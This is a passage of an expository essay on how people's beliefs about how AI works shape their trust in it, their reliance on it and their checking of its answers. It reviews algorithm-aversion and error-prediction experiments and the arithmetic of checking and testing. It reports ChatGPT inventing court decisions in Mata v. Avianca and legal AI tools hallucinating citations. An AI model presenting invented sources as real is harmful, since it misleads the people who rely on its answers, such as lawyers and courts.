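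They still greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Human forecasts were within five percentiles about 14% of the time, while the four groups guessed between 27% and 37%. The people who had watched only the model now estimated that its forecasts would be that close 28% of the time and their own 33% of the time. Because they had corrected their overestimate of the model but not of themselves, they made a worse bet.

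*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) supports this reading. In two experiments, people chose between an AI and a human forecaster after errors of different sizes. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. The aversion appeared when the AI's error was larger than the error people expected from a human, not merely when it was larger than they expected from the AI. If people overrate human forecasters, they hold the AI to a higher standard than real forecasters meet.

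This can't be the whole explanation. In the first Dietvorst study, people who watched both forecasters still rated the model above themselves, at 37% compared with 32%. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human, even when they were about equally confident in both.

### Whether the model could learn

In four of the five studies, participants also compared the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). On average, they rated the human better at "learning from mistakes" (3.67 to 3.91 across studies) and "getting better with practice" (3.63 to 3.85), and the model better at weighing information consistently (2.05 to 2.49). These ratings fit the rule-based mental model, which would lead people to expect a machine to be consistent but unable to learn.

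Someone who fully understood the model could have given the same ratings. The model was a formula that the researchers had fitted to past data, and it did not change during the experiment. Participants knew that it drew on data from hundreds of past students. They were right that it would not learn from its mistakes, and a person can believe that without thinking that anyone wrote its rules by hand.

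They were probably wrong to expect the humans to learn much from feedback. In the second study, everyone made 15 forecasts with feedback before the ten that counted. People's average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles in the first stage to 28.6 in the second, while the model's stayed at 22.6. The humans' supposed ability to learn was therefore no reason to choose their forecasts over the model's.

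These ratings show an ambiguity in the word "learning" that affects most of the later experiments. A system can acquire its behaviour from data before release and then stay fixed, or it can keep improving while people use it. The Dietvorst model was fixed, and so are a chatbot's weights between updates. A user who stops believing that somebody wrote the system's behaviour therefore gains no reason to expect it to correct its errors from one day to the next.

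### Software that visibly improves

If people distrust algorithms that make errors because they think algorithms can't improve, watching one improve should reduce that distrust. To test this, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and to estimate the number of calls on a given day from six facts, including the day of the week, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. Each participant had an adviser, described as either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". Some participants met the adviser only in the final round, which determined their bonus. Others had already seen its estimates, followed by the true numbers, in eight practice rounds.

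In the final round, participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise. The researchers calculated how much weight they gave to the advice:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 5,000 calls, hears 6,000 from the adviser and settles on 5,600, the weight is 0.6, or 60%. The averages were as follows.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human expert | Prediction software |
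|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight rounds, errors staying about the same size | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight rounds, errors shrinking | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People gave more weight to unfamiliar software than to an unfamiliar expert. The difference could be due to chance, but either way the experiment gives no evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. After eight rounds of steady errors, people gave the software far less weight than they had when it was unfamiliar, while the expert's weight did not fall, even though both had given identical estimates. This is the experiment's clearest sign that people judge the same errors more harshly in a machine, though the direct comparison between the expert's 64.2% and the software's 39.9% is only marginally significant. When the software's errors shrank from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the last, people gave it a weight of 63.6%, clearly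 above the 39.9% for software that did not improve.

Participants favored the improving adviser, even though its average error over the eight rounds was larger (6.3% compared with 5.5%) and both advisers had the same error in the eighth. They responded to the trend, and they had good reason to because their bonus depended on the next round.

Whether this trust was also more accurate requires some idea of the right weight, which a rough calculation can supply. When a user's error and an adviser's error are independent and neither leans high or low, the best weight on the adviser is

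w = u² / (u² + a²)

where u is the user's typical error and a is the adviser's. In a pretest, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the steady adviser, which makes the best weight 50%. The improving adviser's error averaged about 4.75% over its last four rounds, and this raises the best weight to about 57%.

By this measure, people relied about ten points too little on the steady software, about six points too much on the improving software, and 14 points too much on the steady human expert. If the software they knew nothing about was as good as the steady adviser, they relied on it 25 points too much. So watching the software improve both raised reliance and brought it closer to the right level, and some of what looks like aversion was a correction of excessive initial trust. The calculation is approximate because the errors may not have been independent and an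 average can hide individuals who ignored the advice or copied it outright.

The experiment does not test the rule-based mental model. Participants saw errors shrink but got no explanation, so a participant who believed that programmers write every rule could have assumed that the vendor was fixing bugs between rounds. Berger and colleagues also note that their learning curve was stylised, and that real machine learning can include temporary losses in performance. People who expect steady improvement may be unprepared for a system that gets worse after an update.

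### Telling people that an algorithm learns

Telling people that a system learns is much easier than having them watch it learn. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested the first approach in seven preregistered studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. They found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. To check this explanation, they tested statistically whether beliefs about learning accounted for people's choices and examined the conditions under which the effect grew or shrank.

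This is stronger evidence than the ratings in the Dietvorst studies that beliefs about learning affect choices, because the researchers changed what people heard and people's choices changed too. Reich and her co-authors call the assumption that algorithms don't learn "often faulty", but that depends on the product. The assumption is correct for a model that stays fixed until its next release.

Labelling an algorithm as "learning" may be enough to produce the effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who could earn money from their decisions in financial or healthcare tasks. People used algorithms more when they had a "learning" label, which meant that their predictions become more precise over time. As the accuracy of the advice rose beyond a threshold, use of the labelled algorithms also increased more than use of the unlabelled ones.

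The accuracy result is encouraging because it suggests that the label can make people respond more strongly to good performance. Above the threshold, reliance became both higher and more sensitive to quality. However, a seller can put the label on any product, and if it increases use of a system that never improves, the extra trust isn't calibrated. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to put the same label on systems that improve, stay the same and get worse, and see whether people still notice the difference.

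People can also come to use algorithms better without changing their beliefs about whether algorithms can learn. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. A sense of control may therefore matter as much as any theory of how the algorithm works. The improved performance is also better evidence than increased use that participants' reliance was well placed.

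### Pre-programmed and adaptive products

Some marketing researchers have manipulated something very close to the rule-based mental model by telling people which kind of algorithm a product contains. *Unveiling the Mind of the Machine* (Hofstetter, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) compared pre-programmed algorithms, which follow fixed rules, with adaptive ones, which can change their own rules. In five studies, people who learned that a product was pre-programmed were generally less willing to adopt it because they thought such algorithms were less creative. They also thought these algorithms were more predictable, which sometimes made the product more appealing.

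Clegg and colleagues later published a version with six studies. The University of St.Gallen's *Gauging consumer preferences regarding algorithm-controlled products* (2023) reports that people preferred adaptive algorithms in products with many possible outcomes, such as voice assistants, but preferred a pre-programmed one for a smart lock, which only has to do a few things.

It is sensible to prefer a predictable lock, but these preferences complicate the first step of the mechanism, in which belief in rules produces high initial trust. Believing that a product follows programmed rules did make people expect it to be predictable, but they valued predictability only in products with a narrow job. A chatbot has about as wide a range of outcomes as any product, so someone who thinks it is pre-programmed may start with low expectations and have less trust to lose.

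The studies measured whether people would want a product, not whether they judged its reliability correctly or how they reacted when it failed. A study could test the whole mechanism by describing one algorithm as pre-programmed and another as trained on data, having both make the same mistakes, and then measuring trust. The learning experiments and the product experiments each contain about half of that design.

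### Fixed criteria and patterns in past data

People may also trust written rules because they seem fair. Fixed criteria apply equally to everyone, and a rejected applicant can check a decision against them. For these reasons, Grange (2022) predicted in *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* that students would find university admission based on fixed criteria fairer than admission based on patterns in past data.

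The 300 participants were students or recent graduates in North America. Each read one of four descriptions of how a graduate programme ranks applicants. In one, a computer system applies quality standards from the school's public admissions policy. In another, it uses historical admission data to predict who will complete the programme. In the third, a member of staff follows the policy, and in the fourth, a member of staff judges from experience. Participants then rated whether the process was unbiased, consistent, explainable, transparent, based on accurate information and open to correction after a mistake.

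Fixed criteria scored 4.20 out of 7 for fairness and the predictive processes scored 4.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for fixed criteria to an advantage of about 0.4 points, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Fairness did matter to participants, since it accounted for more than a third of the variation in their attitudes to the admission process. Using a computer instead of a person made no significant difference to fairness ratings either, though participants worried more that a computer would overlook their particular circumstances (5.20 compared with 4.70).

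To check that people had understood the descriptions of the computer, Grange asked whether the analysis relied only on the criteria in the school's admissions policy. People who had read about the rule-following computer agreed, with an average of 5.65 out of 7. Those who had read about the computer that used historical data averaged 4.71, which is still on the side of agreement. Many of them may have assumed that a computer must be applying the school's rules whatever the description said, or they may have read carelessly. Either way, the two groups' beliefs differed less than the descriptions they had read, which makes it harder to detect an effect of believing that the computer follows rules.

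Grange considered using the term "machine learning" but dropped it because it means different things to different people. People whose applications had all failed might care more about fixed criteria, but the sample included none. No participant saw the system make a wrong decision, so the experiment measured first impressions and did not measure how trust changes after an error.

### People who prefer algorithms

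Many people follow algorithms willingly until they see them fail, and some prefer them to human advisers. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They point out that researchers often cite the 2015 Dietvorst paper as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general, although it is about what happens after people see one err. Together, the two findings match the rise and fall in trust that the mechanism predicts.

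These findings don't show that belief in rules causes either the initial trust or the loss of trust after an error. People may follow an unfamiliar algorithm because they think it has processed more data than they could, which doesn't require believing that someone wrote its instructions by hand. Aversion also depends on the task. Berger and colleagues review research in which it is stronger for subjective or personal matters, such as recommending a joke or a medical treatment, than for numerical forecasts.

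*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". This also counts against the idea that people generally prefer whatever sounds more adaptive, since to many people "algorithm" probably suggests fixed steps and "chatbot" suggests conversation. The preference may reflect trust in rules, or only a low opinion of chatbots.

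*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found that operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Its 127 participants had to detect a signal with and without an aid's help. People may therefore get less than they could from their best tools, even when no visible error has reduced their trust.

### Using a system without trusting it

So far, lower trust has mostly meant less use. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found that this pattern does not always hold among students who use chatbots for coursework. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared correct and wrong explanations of electrical engineering problems from people and AI and talked through their judgements.

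The students trusted teaching assistants, who know where students get stuck, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They relied heavily on AI, even though they distrusted it because it hallucinates and is weak at mathematics, since it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should."

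Eight volunteers from one field can't show how common this is, and the study relied largely on students' reports of their own habits. It does show that the last step of the mechanism can fail, because these students trusted AI less after learning about its errors but did not rely on it less. Pal and colleagues argue that convenience and privacy drove the reliance. If so, correcting the students' picture of how AI works would do little to reduce it.

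An error lowers trust only if someone notices it. Berger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people kept relying on incorrect advice when they could not tell it was wrong. In the forecasting experiments, the researchers revealed the true answer after every round, but chatbot users seldom get such feedback. The students' heavy use is overreliance only if they accept wrong answers, which depends on whether they know where to expect errors and check for them.

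## Predicting and catching wrong answers

Checking takes time, so people who use AI check some answers and accept the rest. How many errors they catch depends on whether they check the right ones. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of a check that would catch it. Accepting the answer unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, so checking pays when

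(1 − p)L > c

If an uncaught error costs $200 and a check costs $2, checking pays whenever the chance of an error is above 1%. Someone who is sure the answer is right puts that chance at zero, so they never check, no matter how large the loss or how cheap the check.

Most people are less certain than that, but they still have to act on an estimate of p. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its user thinks it is right 99.5% of the time. The user skips the $2 check and loses $20 per answer on average. The opposite mistake is cheaper here, because a user who puts p at 90% when it is 99.9% spends $2 per answer to avoid an average loss of 20 cents.

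Knowing a system's overall accuracy is not enough either. The earlier system is right on 99% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of the total, so it is wrong 5.9% of the time. If an uncaught error costs $50 and a check costs $2, the average costs are as follows.

| What the user checks | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.95 |
| Everything | $2.00 |
| Only the unusual cases | $0.65 |
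| A tenth of all answers, all of them routine | $3.10 |

Someone who knows only the 5.9% figure will check everything, because it is above the new 4% threshold. Someone who can recognise the unusual cases pays about a third as much. The person in the last row checks the same amount but checks the wrong cases, and would have saved money by not checking at all.

### Where each mental model puts the errors

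Under the rule-based mental model, errors should follow a clear pattern. If a programmer made a mistake in one instruction, the program should fail whenever it runs that instruction and work the rest of the time. A task's difficulty for people should matter little, since a calculator multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. People with the lookup belief expect errors to come from bad or missing sources, not from the AI making things up. About two thirds of Americans in the Searchlight survey seemed to hold this belief.

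People who think of AI as human-like should expect it to fail at what people find hard and succeed at what people find easy. They should also expect it to have strong and weak subjects, as a person does.

None of these mental models describes language models very well, because a language model can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one. In most experiments on predicting errors, as in the trust experiments, researchers do not ask participants how they think the AI works, so the results show only which mental model the participants' predictions fit.

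### Simple and random error boundaries

A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. To find out how well people learn one, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers play a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether each object was defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid on average only when

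4p > 16(1 − p)

which means that p had to be above 80%. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so nobody could judge the objects by eye. The only way to score well was to learn where Marvin failed, and workers saw after each round whether they had chosen well.

In the simplest versions, Marvin failed on every object that matched a formula, such as "small and circle", and on no others. Workers generally came closer to the best possible play as the rounds went on. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its verdict on small blue ones. After some losses, she learned to override those too. She then made a mistake on another red one before working out that the colour didn't matter.

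Scores were lower when the formula had two parts, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible patterns to consider.

The researchers then made the errors less regular. Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that matched the formula in one version and 70% in another, but never on the other objects. In both versions, the share of workers choosing the best action still rose over time. When Marvin failed on 85% of matching objects and 15% of the rest, that share barely rose and stayed close to 50%.

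The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, accepting its verdict on a non-matching object earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Workers who pressed "compute" every time therefore gave up very little. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers in each condition to remove spam, so ordinary people may learn even the simple boundaries less well than these results suggest.

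The simple boundary is what someone with a rule-based mental model would look for, since it works like a single faulty line of code. The two-sided boundary is closer to what users of language models face. Someone who assumes that every failure has a condition that triggers it may keep looking for that condition or settle on a false one. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because scattered errors are hard to learn whatever people believe about their cause.

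### One level of ability for everything

People also have to judge how far success in one subject carries over to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared how people make this judgment about AI and about other people. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI models whose accuracy in each subject was close to the human partners' accuracy.

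The third of participants who never saw true scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and a human partner by only 0.8. The others saw both true scores after every set. They adjusted quickly at first, but after 16 sets they still rated a high-accuracy AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

To find out whether participants saw separate strengths and weaknesses, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as depending on the difference between ability and difficulty:

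score = f(a − d)

Here a is the ability the participant attributes to the partner, d is how hard the participant thinks the questions are for that partner, and f turns the difference into a score with some random variation. One version of the model had a single ability for each partner, and another had a separate ability for each subject. The second predicted participants' later estimates better, for both human and AI partners. So people noticed that an AI was better at some subjects than others.

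Participants expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. Those with a low-accuracy AI partner lowered their estimates for all four subjects after the first round, even though they had initially underestimated its performance in mathematics and video games. In fact, the AI and human partners' performance varied between subjects in nearly the same way.

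This counts against a purely human-like mental model, which would lead people to expect the same mix of strengths and weaknesses from AI and humans. It fits the lookup belief better, since someone who imagines a large database may expect it to cover art history about as well as cities. The finding also fits the idea that a product is either good or bad, which requires no belief about how the product works. Kelly and colleagues describe it as a bias towards seeing a "general intelligence" in AI. They did not ask participants how they thought the AI produced its answers, so we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

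Whatever its source, the expectation makes checking less efficient. If people use nearly the same p for every subject, they will check too little in the AI's weak subjects and too much in its strong ones.

### Generalising from one answer to another

After seeing how a chatbot answers one question, people revise their beliefs about whether it would get other questions right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalisation function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

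They give a hypothetical example of how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users of the better model may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. Users of the first model keep to arithmetic and get no errors.

The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that were likely to produce one. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise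 their estimates.

According to that model, people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might. This pattern fits the human-like mental model because we judge students the same way. Failing an easy question suggests that a student will have trouble with hard ones, but we learn little when a student passes it.

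Other generalisations fit a view of AI as either a program or a person. People who saw the model Llama-2 keep track of footballers swapping positions became more confident that it could solve an almost identical problem, which it then got wrong. We would expect either a computer program or a person that solved the first problem to solve the second.

To compare eight language models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's actual answers:

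score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it is right. A larger α gives more weight to doubting the wrong answers and corresponds to a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When α is 99, this threshold is 99%, as in the example with a $200 loss and a $2 check.

The researchers averaged the scores and put them on a scale from zero to one. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest, at 0.569. At 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. So when mistakes were more serious, people's expectations matched the most capable model least well.

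That last gap is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from predicted beliefs rather than users' decisions. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers. A score of 0.379 means that people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. Someone who is 62% confident should still check an answer when a mistake costs $200 and a check costs $2. The result is good evidence that people did not get better at doubting wrong answers as models improved, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have missed. All eight models are also several generations old.

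### Errors on tasks that people find easy

People who think of AI as human-like would expect it to fail more often on problems that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether it does with 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them.

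Participants earned money for accurate predictions. When a problem was ten percentage points harder for people, they rated a person 6.5 points less likely to solve it and ChatGPT 3.2 points less likely. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

People with a strictly rule-based mental model should have paid little attention to human difficulty, and people with a strictly human-like one should have adjusted by about 6.5 points. The average adjustment was 3.2 points, halfway between the two. Some participants may have thought of ChatGPT as a person and others as a machine, or each may have mixed the two views, which would fit the interviews in which people described chatbots both ways.

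In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed. This is one of the few studies to manipulate something close to a mental model. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard problems.

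Fifty-nine participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and was described in active sentences. The other 58 saw a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the named-AI group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the named-AI group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

So making the AI seem less human helped people find its error boundary. But the black box was not a program with written rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule-based description would have helped or harmed. The black box description may have helped just by leaving people with no firm idea of where to expect errors, so they had to go by the results.

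The researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the researchers showed parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. Some of the answers were useless but close to the subject. For example, a parent who asked which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one. Others were equally useless but much stranger, as if Dewey had answered the same question with advice about baby food. Parents' belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the stranger errors. Of the parents who saw those errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors.

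Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people judge AI errors by human standards. But people who believe AI looks up answers could react the same way, because a search for car seats that returns baby food seems broken.

How easily an error could have been avoided sometimes affects people's ratings of an AI less than the error itself. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports three experiments in which people rated an AI that had to spot everyone near a railway track. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when it missed someone a human would have spotted easily.

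In an experiment with real payments, whether an AI tool failed on easy or hard tasks had no clear effect on people's use of it. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price only if they had bid at least as much, so their best bid was whatever they thought the chance was worth.

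The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Yet participants' ratings of how much AI helps them fell more after the easy errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

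Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if it is clear enough, as they do with calculators. That would fit the rule-based mental model, but the average bid is a poor test of whether people expected errors where they occurred. Someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones. These changes could cancel out, giving the same average as someone who has not learned the pattern.

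The average bid was also only six cents lower after five errors in ten than after one. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen, the chance to use the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Participants would have to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.

There is little other evidence to help settle this. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

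### Knowing about mistakes and checking for them

Many people know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people representative of the US population. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave similar answers. Respondents also had some idea of what kinds of mistakes to expect, as 30% thought that AI never makes typing or grammatical errors but only 11% thought it never gets facts wrong.

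Survey respondents answered an open question about whether, why and how they check the results. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% described checking rarely or never. These answers are self-reported, and someone who says they "always" check may only reread the result.

The reasons people gave for not checking correspond to the three quantities in the checking rule. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks, where an error would matter little. Others found checking too much effort, saying it took too long or defeated the purpose of using AI. Both can be good reasons. A third group trusted the answers, some because they believed AI looks them up. One trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", and another because its responses come from existing data on the web.

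These last respondents reasoned this way even though the survey began by telling everyone that generative AI "creates new content based on patterns it has learned". Kelley and colleagues do not count how many people gave such answers. The answers are still some of the most direct evidence that the lookup belief can lead people to skip checks, because the respondents themselves gave the belief as their reason.

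If 70% of people know that AI makes mistakes, ignorance of this can't explain most missed errors. Knowing that some answers are wrong doesn't tell people which ones to check. About 11% said they check a result if it seems suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. This catches an answer about baby food when the question was about car seats, but it will miss an invented court case with a plausible name.

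Survey respondents also highlighted helpful and unhelpful phrases in sample warnings. They disliked general statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred phrases such as "double-check for accuracy". Many wanted to know how to check, how often AI is wrong, and which subjects it handles more reliably. They would need this information to estimate p for a particular answer.

Survey respondents reacted especially badly to text about AI giving inconsistent results. This may be because people expect a program to give the same answer every time, although inconsistency is unwelcome in any product. The survey measured which warnings people liked, and those warnings won't necessarily make people check answers more. Several of the survey's authors work at Google, which has to put such warnings on its own products.

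Knowing how machine learning works doesn't reliably prevent missed errors either. In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared crowd sizes in photographs and told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars. Some questions came with a recommendation from a real image-recognition model, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. People followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right alone. This included people who knew a lot about machine learning and people who were shown that the model's confidence was low.

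These participants could have judged the photographs for themselves. If people who understand machine learning well still accept wrong answers when they can check, their errors must have causes other than the rule-based mental model.

### A lawyer and a "super search engine"

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline in New York, the belief that ChatGPT looks up its answers seems to have undermined a check that a lawyer made. The passenger's lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel (2023) explains how this happened in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, quoting the lawyers' testimony.

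Steven Schwartz did the research. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, and he had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family. He testified that he had assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side of a point about time limits, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. ChatGPT supplied names, citations and summaries of decisions that did not exist.

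Schwartz knew how to look up a citation and had confirmed two of the cases in his firm's database. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* but could not find it. In March 2023 the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases either. At the hearing, Schwartz said he had thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

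This makes sense if a chatbot can only return documents that exist. Let f be the chance that a case is invented, as a lawyer sees it before searching, and s the chance that a search will miss a real case. After a failed search, the chance that the case is invented is

f / (f + (1 − f)s)

If f is 1% and s is 5%, the failed search raises the chance of an invented case to about 17%. That is well above the 1% at which a $2 check is worth making to avoid a $200 loss. If f is zero, the chance stays zero however many searches fail. A person who thinks invention is impossible will always explain the missing case some other way, so the check cannot catch the error.

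Judge Castel believed only part of this account. Schwartz claimed that until an order of 4 May he could not imagine ChatGPT producing several fictitious cases. Castel called this "highly dubious", because by then Schwartz had read the airline's objection, understood that the court could not find the cases, and failed to find two of them himself. Schwartz also gave two versions of ChatGPT's answer when he asked whether *Varghese* was real. In May he wrote that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, and in June he wrote that its answer had confirmed his suspicions.

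The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. A lawyer facing sanctions has good reason to claim an honest misunderstanding, so the case is better evidence of why Schwartz first relied on ChatGPT than of why he kept defending its output.

His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. He checked only its style, because he trusted a man he had worked with for more than 25 years. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text with obvious faults. The *Varghese* decision begins with a claim over one man's death, turns into a claim by another man who missed his flight, and stops without a conclusion. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish". A careful reader would have had reason to doubt it without knowing anything about how ChatGPT works.

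### Court cases since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which someone relied on material that AI had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them issued that year. The total had roughly tripled by 10 October 2026, when it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

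The total includes people without lawyers, such as a litigant in California who received a warning in December 2025 over three invented cases. It leaves out any fabrication that nobody noticed. It also grows as more people use AI and as judges and opposing lawyers learn what to look for, so we can't tell from it whether the typical user has become more careless. The total dates quickly too. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, analysed American cases from the database and warned that its sample went out of date almost immediately.

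The database records what people filed, so it can't show how they thought AI worked. In early 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say that he took ChatGPT for a search engine. After three years of news reports about invented cases, fewer lawyers can be unaware of the risk, but the database has kept growing. Many of the newer entries probably result more from haste, or from confidence in a particular answer, than from a belief that a chatbot cannot invent anything.

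Some legal research products search a collection of cases before a language model writes the answer. They still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). At those rates, if an uncaught error costs $200 and a check costs $2, accepting an answer unchecked costs $34 to $66 on average. A lawyer who uses such a product is right to think that it looks things up, but wrong to infer that the answer must match what the search found.

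## How managers test, instruct and repair AI systems

A manager who puts an AI system to work has to judge thousands of answers in advance, whereas the lawyers in *Mata* had to judge one at a time. Managers do this by testing the system, giving it instructions and having its faults repaired, and habits from ordinary software can mislead them in all three tasks. There is much less evidence that managers have these habits, or that a rule-based mental model causes them, because most of the available studies examine AI systems rather than managers' beliefs.

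### How many clean trials are enough

Two messages, one with the word "click" and one without, are enough to test Graham's rule. Sending either again adds nothing, because the same code will give the same result. A manager who expects an AI system to work this way might try ten typical requests and approve the system if all ten answers are good.

Suppose the system gets 2% of requests wrong. The chance that it passes ten independent trials is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so this test would usually miss the problem. In general, a system with failure rate q passes n trials in a row with probability

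(1 − q)ⁿ

A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row, and this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299.

| Clean trials in a row | Chance that a system failing 2% of the time passes them all | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
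|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 470 in total to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since a system that handles 2,000 requests a day would get 20 wrong. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

Managers of large conventional programs may already know that ten trials are too few, because such programs also have more possible paths than anyone can test. But engineers can read a conventional program's code to decide which cases to try, while with a language model they have to rely much more on sampling.

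### Whether the trials resemble real use

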